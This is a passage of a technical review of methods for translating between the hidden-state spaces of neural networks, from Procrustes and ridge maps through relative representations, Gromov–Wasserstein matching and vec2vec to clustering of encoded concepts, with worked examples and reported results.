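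$$\sum_i y_i\cdot(Rx_i) = \sum_k \sigma_k Q_{kk}, \qquad Q = U^\top R V .$$

$Q$ is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when $Q$ is the identity. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero then gives the scale:

$$R = UV^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2} .$$

In effect, the fit keeps the turning in $M$ and replaces its uneven stretching with one overall scale.

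Three pairs in two dimensions are enough to see it work. The points are already centred:

| Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) |

The cross-product matrix and the resulting rotation are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ stretches the sender's first axis by 12 and its second by 4, and rotates both by 90 degrees anticlockwise, while $R$ keeps only the rotation. The squared lengths of the sender points add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the scale is the sum of the two stretch factors divided by 8, or (12 + 4)/8 = 2. The map reproduces all three receiver points exactly. It rotates an unseen sender point (1, 1) to (−1, 1), then doubles it to (−2, 2).

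Suppose the receiver actually represents that concept at (2, 2). The translation is then off by 4 units, but the fitting error does not reveal this because it is zero on all three pairs. A more flexible linear map would not help. The point (1, 1) is the sum of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), so any linear map that fits the first two pairs must send it to (0, 4) + (−2, −2), which is (−2, 2) again.

Adding the fourth pair, recentring and refitting gives a rotation of 79 degrees and a scale of 1.71. The new point moves to about (−0.5, 2.0), still 2.5 units from its target, and the translation of input 1, previously exact, is now 1.6 units off. The formula also returns a point when the receiver has no such concept. If the receiver uses the area around (−2, 2) for something else, its later layers will process the translated state as that instead.

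### Maps that stretch, shrink or bend

Ordinary least squares drops the restriction to rotations and allows any matrix. With $C = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which records how much the sender's states vary in each direction, the solution is

$$W = M C^{-1} .$$

It can stretch one direction and flatten another, or shear a square into a slanted parallelogram, but it still sends straight lines to straight lines (or single points) and midpoints to midpoints.

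Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$, which gives

$$W = M (C + \lambda I)^{-1} .$$

In the example, $C$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Least squares returns the Procrustes map, since that map fits the pairs perfectly. Ridge with $\lambda = 2$ sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1.5) instead of (−2, 2). It shrinks the contribution of the sender's second coordinate by half and that of the first by only a quarter, because the paired states vary less along the second. This reduces accuracy when the pairs are exact, but real pairs are noisy, and shrinking makes the map rely less on directions in which the paired states vary little. Experimenters choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on pairs left out of the fit.

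A small trained network can bend the space as well. Lähner and Moeller used one with three layers,

$$g(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 ,$$

and trained it by gradient descent, since no closed formula exists. Given enough hidden neurons it can approximate any continuous map, including one that folds two distant clusters onto the same spot.

More flexible translators have more parameters to fit. Between two 100-dimensional spaces, a rotation has 4,950 free parameters, a matrix has 10,000, and the widest of these networks has about 240,000. Lähner and Moeller trained autoencoders on handwritten digits from different random starts, translated states from one to another, and measured the error of the final images. The receiving autoencoder's error on its own states was 0.473.

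| Pairs | Rotation and shift | Linear map | Three-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.522 | 0.480 | 0.625–0.649 |
| 300 | 0.517 | 0.478 | 0.589–0.615 |
| whole training set | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.481–0.484 |

With a few hundred pairs the networks failed to generalise to new digits, and even with the whole training set they did slightly worse than a matrix. In two-dimensional latent spaces they did better. With the whole training set, the best network scored 0.704 (lower is better), against 0.795 for the linear map, 0.899 for the rotation and 0.646 for the receiver's own states. The relation between those small spaces must have been noticeably curved, which is a reason for caution about the near-rotations that Moschella and colleagues saw in their two-dimensional plots.

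Real networks often have states of different lengths. Least squares, ridge and small networks still work because $W$ can be rectangular. A rotation needs equal dimensions, so Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, add zeros to the shorter states until the lengths match. When a 384-dimensional sender feeds a 768-dimensional receiver, the translated states vary along at most 384 directions in the receiver's space, and the other directions stay at their average. Translating from 768 dimensions to 384 discards half the rotated coordinates, along with any concept the sender represents only in them.

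### Describing a state by its similarity to anchors

The method that started the recent line of work fits no map at all. Moschella and colleagues choose $K$ inputs as anchors and replace each state with its cosine similarities to the anchors' states:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \cos(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_K)\big)$$

They call this a relative representation. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a space changes none of the angles, so two networks that differ only in those ways give every input the same description. With the three inputs above as anchors, the sender's (1, 1) and the receiver's (−2, 2) both become (0.71, 0, −1). If the receiver's vector for the concept were (2, 2) instead, its description would be (0.71, −1, 0), which doesn't match the sender's. The description always has $K$ entries, so networks of different widths can also be compared.

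The first test of this method used FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text. With 300 random anchors and about 20,000 shared words, the average similarity between a word's two descriptions was 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the raw vectors. The Word2Vec description closest to a word's FastText description usually belonged to the same word. The lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped much less, sharing 34 to 39 per cent of their combined entries.

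To test stitching, researchers trained autoencoders whose decoders took relative representations as input, then combined encoders and decoders from different training runs. This raised the average reconstruction error across four image datasets from 2.8 to 8.2 thousandths. With ordinary coordinates, the error rose from 1.6 to 100.6 thousandths.

Larger pretrained networks lost more accuracy. In one test, a classifier was trained on the relative representations of one vision transformer and then given those of a smaller one. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) fell from 92 to 84 on a task with 20 broad classes, and from 79 to 48 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Angles to the anchors thus preserved broad categories much better than fine ones, roughly as expected from the similarity scores.

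The method also requires training the receiver's late layers on relative representations, so applying it to a finished classifier means retraining those layers.

### Translating directly

Maiorca and colleagues avoided the retraining by returning to fitted maps. They used the anchors' statistics to rescale every coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, then compared several kinds of map between pretrained encoders. For each receiving encoder, they trained a linear classifier on that encoder's own states, then gave the classifier states translated from another encoder. The table gives average accuracy over all encoder pairs for two image tasks (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes) and two text tasks (classifying questions by type in TREC and encyclopedia entries by topic in DBpedia).

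| Task | Own encoder | Relative representations | Least squares | Rotation | Affine, by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

An affine map is a linear map plus a constant shift. Maiorca and colleagues took the rotation's success as evidence that the true relation between these encoders is mostly a rotation. Lähner and Moeller, working at the same time, found that a linear map clearly outperformed a rotation, and concluded that the relation is not mostly a rotation.

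The number of pairs may explain much of this conflict. Maiorca and colleagues used about as many anchors as the states had dimensions, which is close to the worst case for plain least squares. With that many anchors, the matrix has just enough free parameters to fit every pair exactly, including the noise, and $C$ is so close to singular that its inverse magnifies the noise. A plot in Maiorca's thesis fits this account. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of least squares drops sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors and then recovers, while the rotation has the highest median accuracy from about 300 anchors on. Several of the encoders are of a kind that typically has 768 dimensions, which is within the range where the drop occurs.

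The affine column supports the same conclusion. If both sets of anchors have mean zero and both maps minimise squared error, the best constant shift is zero, so the affine and least-squares maps have the same best solution. Any difference between them must come from the fitting procedure. Stopping gradient descent early keeps the map's weights small in directions that the anchors only weakly support, much as ridge does.

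Lähner and Moeller mostly had two to five times as many pairs as dimensions. Maiorca and colleagues also had more pairs than dimensions (1,000 for 500) when they fitted maps between autoencoders, and least squares did as well as the rotation or slightly better. On handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between translated states and the receiver's own was 0.92 for least squares and 0.90 for the rotation. Maiorca and colleagues concluded that a rotation does not fully describe the relation between autoencoders. Lähner and Moeller found a larger gap between the two methods when the autoencoders had different designs. When they used 200 pairs to translate from a convolutional autoencoder (a design built for images) to a plain one, the error was 0.162 for the linear map and 0.355 for the rotation, compared with 0.058 for the receiver alone.

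Maiorca and colleagues also translated between text and images. They used N24News, a collection of news articles with pictures, and fitted rotations on 2,000 pairs. Some classifiers trained only on the pictures did better with translated article text than with the pictures themselves. The text encoders had evidently encoded more information about an article's topic, and the rotation preserved enough of it for the picture classifier to use.

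### From relative representations back to ordinary coordinates

Direct translation becomes laborious with many networks because each pair needs its own fitted map. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and each pair needs two maps unless the first is easy to invert. The same ten networks need only ten relative descriptions, one for each. Maiorca's thesis organises the field around the trade-off between these two approaches.

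Maiorca and Moschella, in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, combine the two methods. They describe the sender's state by its similarities to the sender's anchors, then look for the receiver state that has the same similarities to the receiver's anchors. If the rows of $A_X$ and $A_Y$ hold the anchors' states in the two spaces, scaled to length 1, the result is

$$\hat y = A_Y^{+} A_X\, x$$

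where $A_Y^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which solves the equations as nearly as possible. With enough anchors this equals $C_Y^{-1}M$, where $C_Y$ and $M$ are the receiver's version of $C$ and the cross-product matrix for the scaled anchors. Least squares has the same ingredients in a different order, with the inverse taken on the sender's side. In the three-point example both recover the 90-degree turn.

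Cosines discard the length of a state, so the method gives the translated state a typical length for the receiver. A classifier's top class usually stays the same, because multiplying the input of a linear classifier by a positive number multiplies all the class scores equally, apart from the constant offsets. In the thesis's tests on small networks with two hidden layers, those using ReLU or a similar steadily rising function kept their accuracy over a wide range of input lengths, but one using a cosine function did not.

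Inverting $A_Y$ causes more trouble. Anchors that nearly duplicate one another give it a high condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction, and inverting such a matrix amplifies small errors. On TREC, pruning the anchors to a few distinct ones gave the best accuracy. The thesis reports accuracies of 0.73 on TREC and 0.62 on CIFAR-100 for this method, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 when each receiver used its own encoder.

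### Matching states or minimising task loss

All the fitted maps so far minimise the distance between translated states and the receiver's own:

$$L_{\text{state}} = \sum_i \lVert T(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

The other common objective ignores the receiver's states and scores only its final answers. If $h$ stands for the receiver's remaining layers, which stay frozen, $t_i$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong one, then

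$$L_{\text{task}} = \sum_i \ell\big(h(T(x_i)),\, t_i\big) .$$

Matching states requires only unlabelled inputs that both networks can process. Minimising task loss requires labels and gradients through the receiver, but the receiver does not have to process the original inputs. This second method could in principle connect a text model to an image classifier without any image–text pairs, as long as the texts were labelled with the classifier's categories.

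The two objectives can give very different maps. Suppose the receiver in the three-point example computes its answer from the second coordinate alone, and the correct answers are 4, −2 and −2. The task loss is then zero for every matrix whose second row is (2, 0), whatever the first row contains. If the first row is all zeros, the matrix sends inputs 2 and 3 to the same point, (0, −2), although the receiver's own states for those inputs are 4 units apart. A low task loss is therefore weak evidence about how well the map translates the parts of the state that the task does not use. A flexible translator can even learn to solve the task itself.

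Matching states has the opposite weakness. It weights each direction by how much the states vary along it, regardless of how the receiver uses that direction. This weakness turned a dog into a horse in the earlier six-picture example.

In a review of trained stitching layers, Maiorca finds that one linear or affine layer is often enough to connect two networks with the same architecture, even if one was trained with labels and the other without.

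### How many pairs, and which ones

Least squares with centring needs at least $d + 1$ pairs to determine the matrix between two $d$-dimensional spaces, and considerably more to average out the noise. With fewer than $d + 1$ pairs, many matrices fit equally well. Lähner and Moeller then take the one with the smallest entries, though they note that it is unclear whether this choice is meaningful.

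The choice of map determines what happens in directions that the pairs don't cover. If the points in the worked example had a third coordinate that was zero in all three pairs, in both spaces, the smallest-entries matrix would send the sender state (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0), erasing whatever the third coordinate meant. A rotation, which cannot erase anything, would send the state to (0, 0, 2) or (0, 0, −2), and the pairs don't determine which. If the third coordinate stood for how formal a text is, the smallest-entries matrix would drop formality and the rotation might reverse it.

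Even a concept in the pairs has little influence if it is rare, because both fits minimise the total error over all pairs. Spreading the pairs out helps somewhat. Moschella and colleagues compared anchors chosen at random with frequent words, words near cluster centres, and words as far apart as possible. The words farthest apart gave the best neighbour overlap and retrieval, but the differences were small, so they kept using random anchors.

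Class averages can replace individual pairs when two networks share only a set of labels. Lähner and Moeller matched the mean state of each digit class in one autoencoder with that class's mean in the other. In two dimensions, these ten pairs worked as well as ten random ones. In 50 dimensions, they provided far too little information to fit the linear map, and the error was 0.747, compared with 0.490 for 200 random pairs.

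The pairs also define what counts as "the same". Maiorca contrasts two ways of pairing. A map fitted to photographs paired with captions preserves what a picture shows, while a map fitted to ordinary pictures paired with Van Gogh-style versions of the same scenes adds the style. Both correspondences are legitimate, but a map fitted to one is useless for the other.

Paired examples from a different subject area can still work if the encoders handle that subject well. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in English, then applied it to reviews in other languages, each language with its own encoder. Their paired examples, called anchors, were either reviews with their machine translations or parallel sentences from Wikipedia.

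| Language of the reviews | F1, review anchors | F1, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English (no swap) | 90 | 90 |
| Spanish | 83 | 79 |
| French | 78 | 70 |
| Japanese | 66 | 66 |

Switching to Wikipedia anchors lowered the score for French by eight points and did not lower it for Japanese. In both cases, changing the language lowered the score more than changing the anchors did.

Maiorca expects that no choice of pairs will align networks trained on unrelated data or for incompatible purposes. None of the fourteen methods in the thesis tests this, and the thesis gives no way to tell in advance whether two networks are similar enough. The experimenter finds out by testing the translator on held-out pairs.

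## Finding a translation without paired examples

Paired examples are sometimes unavailable. Someone may have hidden states from a network they cannot run, or a set of pictures and a separate set of texts with no captions to link them. The translation must then rely on how points are arranged within each space. If "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "van" in the sender's space, the receiver's "cat" should have similar relations to the other points in its space. Unpaired methods search for a matching, or a map, under which the two sets of relations agree.

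### Matching concepts by their relations

Cognitive scientists came to this problem by asking how two people can share a concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to a person's other concepts, two people with different beliefs never share a concept. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, replied that the two people's concepts need only correspond. Joan may know that mushrooms grow from spores while John thinks they grow from seeds, but their mushroom concepts still correspond if they have equivalent places among Joan's and John's other concepts.

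Their program, ABSURDIST, receives only the distances between concepts within each system. It keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible match, starting near 0.5. If $C(r,y)$ is the current score for matching concept $r$ in system A to concept $y$ in system B, the evidence for matching $q$ to $x$ is

$$R(q,x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\sum_{y\neq x} e^{-|D_A(q,r)-D_B(x,y)|}\;C(r,y)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances and $n$ is the number of concepts in the smaller system. A match gains support when $q$ is about as far from $r$ as $x$ is from $y$, and this counts for more as the score for $r$ and $y$ rises. Rival matches for $q$ or $x$ lower the score. After a few thousand updates, most scores are close to 0 or 1.

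Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points in a plane and slightly displaced copies of them. With 0.3 per cent noise, it recovered every match in fewer than half of the three-point systems, 74 per cent of the five-point systems and 92 per cent of the fifteen-point systems. Larger systems were easier to match because each point had more relations to identify it. The program could also distinguish two points with the same distances to their neighbours (187, 278, 333 and 400), because the neighbours at those distances were arranged differently.

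Giving the program one correct match as a hint also helped it find others. In fifteen-point systems with 0.6 per cent noise, it got 31 per cent of matches right without a hint. If the hint had fixed only that one match, accuracy would have risen to about 36 per cent, but the actual gain was much larger.

Noise below 1 per cent is far less than the mismatch between real conceptual systems. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love therefore compared word vectors learned from web text with object vectors learned from about 9 million images, based on which labelled objects appeared together. The two systems shared 434 concepts. Roads and Love scored a proposed matching by listing the similarities between all pairs of concepts in each system and calculating the rank correlation between the two lists.

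More accurate matchings generally scored higher when there were enough concepts. The correlation between accuracy and score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. In small systems, many wrong matchings scored higher than the right one. Adding a third system, learned from sounds, reduced the number of these wrong matchings.

The score distinguished concepts from different groups much better than concepts from the same group. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the score by an average of 1.31 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent for two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple.

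Roads and Love showed that the information exists but did not show how to find it. They sampled matchings whose accuracy they already knew, and 434 concepts allow more than $10^{950}$ matchings, too many to check one by one. People may still use some of this information. According to *Aligning to learn*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, children appear to align systems such as text and images when they learn labels for objects.

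### The Gromov–Wasserstein objective

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, turned the search into a minimisation problem and used it to translate words between languages without a dictionary. Let $D^X_{ik}$ be the distance between sender points $i$ and $k$, and $D^Y_{jl}$ the distance between receiver points $j$ and $l$. The unknown is a table $\Gamma$ whose entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight on the match between $i$ and $j$. With $n$ points in each space, the entries are non-negative and each row and column adds up to $1/n$. The best table minimises

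$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D^X_{ik}-D^Y_{jl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}$$

In words, if the table matches $i$ to $j$ and $k$ to $l$, then $i$ and $k$ should be as far apart as $j$ and $l$. The sum never compares a sender point directly with a receiver point, so the two spaces can have different coordinates and even different numbers of dimensions.

Finding the best one-to-one matching is a form of the quadratic assignment problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed partial matches and improved the table of matches step by step. For large vocabularies, they matched a subset of the words, fitted a Procrustes map to the result and applied it to the rest. Their translations were about as good as those of the best earlier unpaired methods, though the search took longer for distantly related languages.

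### Symmetry and false matches

Unpaired methods can fail when the points are symmetric, as are the sender's three points from the earlier worked example, (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose the receiver has the same three points without labels. The first is $\sqrt{10}$ from each of the others, which are 2 apart. Matching every point to itself gives an objective value of 0, but so does swapping the last two, because the swap preserves every distance, so no unpaired method can tell which matching is correct.

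The example also shows why the search is difficult. Exchanging the first two points gives a penalty of 0.60, so the objective correctly rules out that matching. But a table that divides the weight of each of the last two points equally between both candidates gives a penalty of 0.89, although it is the average of two perfect answers. The penalty rises between the two solutions, and a step-by-step search can end on either side of this rise. With more points, there are also local minima with no good answer.

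Adding a fourth point at (1, 1) makes the matching unique. Its distance is 2 from (−1, 1) and $\sqrt{8}$ from (−1, −1), so exchanging those two now gives a mismatch of 0.17, and only the correct matching gives 0. A fourth point at (1, 0) would not have helped, because it is equally far from both.

Concepts can be symmetric in the same way. If "left" and "right" have identical relations to everything else in both systems, those relations can't show which concept in one system corresponds to "left" in the other. Roads and Love note that concepts that are all equally similar to one another can't be matched. Sparse systems are hard to translate because they contain few relations that could break such ties. Adding concepts helps only if they relate differently to the tied ones.

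A unique matching can still be wrong. In the paired version of the example, the receiver represented the first three inputs at (0, 4), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the fourth concept at (2, 2) instead of the predicted (−2, 2). After rescaling, exactly one matching between the two sets of four points preserves every distance exactly, but it swaps the second and third inputs, so half of its matches are wrong. Fitting a map to the true pairs leaves errors that reveal the disagreement, which can't be detected from the distances alone.

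### Training a translator adversarially

Word vectors suit this kind of matching because two languages largely have words for the same things. Two collections of sentences, however, may not have a single sentence in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this case, vec2vec, which learns a map between vector spaces instead of matching individual vectors. It translates between text encoders, which are networks that turn a whole passage into one vector (its embedding), usually for search.

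Each encoder has an input adapter, a small network that takes its vectors into a shared space, and an output adapter that takes them back out. A common network $T$ works in between. To translate a vector $u$ from encoder 1 to encoder 2, vec2vec computes

$$F_{1\to2}(u) = B_2\big(T(A_1(u))\big)$$

where $A_1$ is the first encoder's input adapter and $B_2$ is the second encoder's output adapter. Four losses train all these parts together.

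The adversarial loss comes from discriminators, which are networks trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones. The translator is trained to produce vectors that the discriminators cannot tell apart from genuine ones. Other discriminators compare the two encoders' vectors in the shared space. The adversarial loss makes the overall distributions of vectors match, but a translator could satisfy it and still give each text the vector of a different text.

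A reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector that is mapped into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space. The cycle loss does the same for a vector translated into the other encoder's space and back, so that $F_{2\to1}(F_{1\to2}(u))$ is close to $u$. This discourages the translator from mapping different texts to the same vector, but it doesn't penalise a translator that swaps two texts on the way out and swaps them back on the return. The geometry loss penalises changes in the dot products between text vectors, which rules out most swaps. A mirror image of the three-point example would still satisfy all four losses.

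Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the vectors of new passages and measured how often the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same passage. This top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00 for pairs of encoders built on different pretrained transformers. For one such pair, removing the cycle loss, the geometry loss or the shared-space discriminators reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00.

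Six of the twenty directions tested provide little evidence about translation, because they connect encoders built on the same model, BERT. Between those encoders, untranslated vectors already matched the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of translation quality. Vec2vec's translations from the encoder Granite to the encoder GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, but a Gromov–Wasserstein baseline reached 0.85 while almost never ranking the right passage first.

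### Where vec2vec failed, and what it revealed

Training was unstable. Only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated encoders reached 80 per cent accuracy within a fixed number of passes, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but someone without pairs can't measure accuracy and would need another way to identify a good one. The method also needed many unpaired examples. Accuracy was 0.81 with 50,000 vectors from GTE and a million from the other encoder, GTR, but 0.01 with 10,000 from GTE.

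Results were much worse with CLIP, the network trained on image–caption pairs. Accuracy was 0.35 from Granite to CLIP and 0.72 in the other direction, but 0.00 both ways between GTE and CLIP. Even so, when captions translated from Granite to CLIP were used to search 5,000 photographs, the right photograph was among the first 16 results 23 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for CLIP's own caption vectors.

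Without further training, the translators worked fairly well on tweets, with accuracies of 0.53 to 1.00 between unrelated encoders. On medical records, the range was 0.01 to 0.60. The records may account for part of this drop, since they seem harder to tell apart. Even without translation, accuracy between the related encoders Stella and E5 fell from 0.99 on the Wikipedia passages to 0.59 on the records.

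The translated vectors still revealed something about the hidden texts, which matters for security because a thief might obtain a database of vectors without the texts or the encoder. Jha and colleagues compared each translated vector with the receiver's vectors for possible topics or diseases. Choosing from 19 topics, they guessed a correct one for 24 to 38 per cent of tweets, about as often as with an encoder's own vectors. For medical records whose vectors came from an unrelated encoder, the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions included a correct one in 9 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 76 to 100 per cent using an encoder's own vectors.

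The researchers also fed translated vectors to an existing method for reconstructing text. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that the reconstructions leaked information about 80 per cent of 50 company emails. The test was lenient, since any information counted, but the reconstructions included names, dates and financial details. The translator let existing tools for the receiving model work on another model's vectors, without adding anything to the receiving model.

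### The same task with linear steps

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that neither adversarial training nor a curved map was necessary. After centring both sets of vectors and scaling each vector to length 1, the method groups each set into 20 clusters. It matches the cluster centres by looking for the ordering $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

where $S^A$ and $S^B$ hold the cosine similarities between centres in each space. Matching 20 centres takes seconds, whereas matching tens of thousands of sentences would be impractical.

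Any one clustering can give a bad match, so the method repeats this step 30 times and uses the matched centres from all 30 rounds as anchors for relative representations. It then pairs each sender sentence with the average vector of the 50 receiver sentences whose relative representations are most similar to its own. A Procrustes fit to these artificial pairs gives a first map.

To refine the map, the method translates a sample of sender vectors and averages the 50 nearest receiver vectors for each. It then refits the rotation and blends it with the previous map, repeating the whole process up to 100 times. A final pass uses 500 clusters to correct errors in the broad layout.

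Dar used 60,000 sentences in total, and no sentence in the sender's training set appeared in the receiver's. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. The table gives top-1 accuracies for some of the pairs.

| Sender → receiver | Untranslated | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
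| GTE → GTR | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| E5 → GTE (both BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Since a good linear map existed, the lower vec2vec scores were failures of the search. Between GTR and GTE, the linear method often reached a poorer solution with 20 clusters. With 30 clusters this was rare, and even the poorer solutions found the right sentence about 90 per cent of the time. These results cover only five text encoders on Natural Questions, so they don't show whether a linear map would also do better than vec2vec on medical records or with CLIP.

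### Rotating one cloud onto another

A method from August 2026 dispenses with matching altogether. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale every state to length 1, so that both clouds lie on a sphere, and then turn one cloud until its dense regions lie on the dense regions of the other. If $\theta_{ij}(R)$ is the angle between sender state $i$ after rotation $R$ and receiver state $j$, the method maximises

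$$J_\sigma(R) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\exp\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}(R)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of states. A large $\sigma$ lets distant pairs count, and a small one counts only close pairs. The search starts with $\sigma$ at about 4 and reduces it to about 0.1, so it aligns the overall clouds first, then clusters, then individual points.

Because of near-symmetries, several rotations score equally well when $\sigma$ is large, and a run that settles on the wrong one is stuck once $\sigma$ shrinks. Narayanaswamy and colleagues therefore restarted the search 50 times from random rotations and kept the result with the highest score. They tested the method by stitching together pairs of image classifiers with the same design, using 1,024 pictures to find the rotation. They compared it with a supervised Procrustes fit that used all 1,024 pictures as anchors.

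| Task | Stitching accuracy, all anchors | Stitching accuracy, no anchors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% |

These conditions were favourable because the networks shared a design and a task, and their states formed distinct classes. For CLIP's space and for word vectors, the method often still needed anchors. With 100 known English–French word pairs, it ranked the right translation first for "forest", second for "horse" and seventh for "bird", none of which were among the known pairs. Small changes to its settings could also have large effects.

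The same closeness measure can reveal a concept that one network lacks. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data with no zeros and aligned its space with that of an ordinary classifier, this time using anchors. The ordinary classifier's states for zeros had few close counterparts in the other space. An unpaired method that has to match every point would have matched those zeros to some other digit.

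### Pictures and texts without captions

Matching pictures with texts is harder still, which is consistent with the weaker alignment that Herbst and colleagues measured between vision and language networks. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tried to connect seven set-ups of vision encoders with three text encoders, using photographs and captions from separate halves of a collection. Its baseline alternates between assigning texts to pictures under the current map and refitting a rotation to those assignments. A run counted as a failure if, on average, more than 5 per cent of texts ranked above a picture's true caption, and 68 of 105 runs failed.

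Yin and colleagues then pooled the encoders. All the vision encoders can process the same pictures, so an experimenter can match their states picture by picture, and can match the text encoders' states text by text. The researchers joined the matched states into one vector per picture and one per text, compressed both to 768 dimensions and searched for a single rotation between the two pools. They then used Procrustes maps to connect each encoder to its pool. None of the 105 runs failed, and the average share of texts ranked above the true caption fell from 14.6 to 1.0 per cent.

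Pooling seems to work by diluting the peculiarities of individual encoders. CKA between the two pools was 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for individual pairs, and sets of encoders with higher CKA tended to give better translations. Roads and Love similarly found that a third system makes matching easier. The approach does not suit a stolen database from an unknown encoder, because nobody can run that encoder on new inputs. The resulting maps were also far from precise, averaging 19.6 per cent accuracy when used to classify images in ten collections.

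It is still hard to recognise a bad map without paired examples. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that high scores at a small $\sigma$ were associated with good stitching on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the score could serve as a check. Yin and colleagues found that their baseline's objective could be high even when the matches were wrong. They proposed checking whether maps fitted separately between other encoders give the same matches, which is possible only when other encoders are available.

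### The strong Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues conjectured only that capable networks converge. Jha and colleagues make a stronger claim about networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. They assert that these networks converge on a universal latent space, and that one can learn to translate between them without paired examples.

The second half of this claim has good support for the text encoders they tested. Dar reached the same result with a nearly rigid map, which is much less able to produce a spurious correspondence. But in both cases the sender's and receiver's texts came from one source, so the two clouds had nearly the same shape to begin with. Neither result shows what would happen if one database held legal contracts and the other recipes. Balestriero and LeCun's joint-embedding theorem doesn't answer this either, because it guarantees that a rotation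 exists under ideal conditions but not that the shapes of two clouds are enough to identify it.

The evidence for a universal space is weaker. Jha and colleagues trained a separate translator for each pair of encoders, and each pair had its own shared space. If all the encoders shared one space, translating from Granite to GTR and then to E5 should give nearly the same vector as translating directly from Granite to E5.

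Top-1 accuracy can be high even when the two spaces do not coincide. After centring, Dar's translated vectors had average cosine similarities of only 0.49 to 0.71 with their targets, or angles of roughly 45 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was still high because the vectors of unrelated sentences in a 768-dimensional space tend to be close to 90 degrees apart. A translation this loose can identify a passage among thousands of unrelated ones, but it may confuse two passages that differ in a single detail.

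## Aligning clusters and hierarchies of concepts

If a translator can find the right passage among thousands but confuses two near-identical ones, it has kept the broad groups in the sending network's space but lost some of the divisions within them. Average error hides this loss, so detecting it requires comparing how the two networks group their inputs and how those groups are nested.

### Finding the groups

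In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of hidden states in seven language models without specifying the groups in advance. They collected hidden states for 25,000 different words, each in up to ten contexts, and clustered them layer by layer. Their procedure starts with every state in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the pair that adds least to the spread within clusters, and stops when 1,000 clusters remain. In BERT, one cluster contained religious vocabulary and another words for parts of the face.

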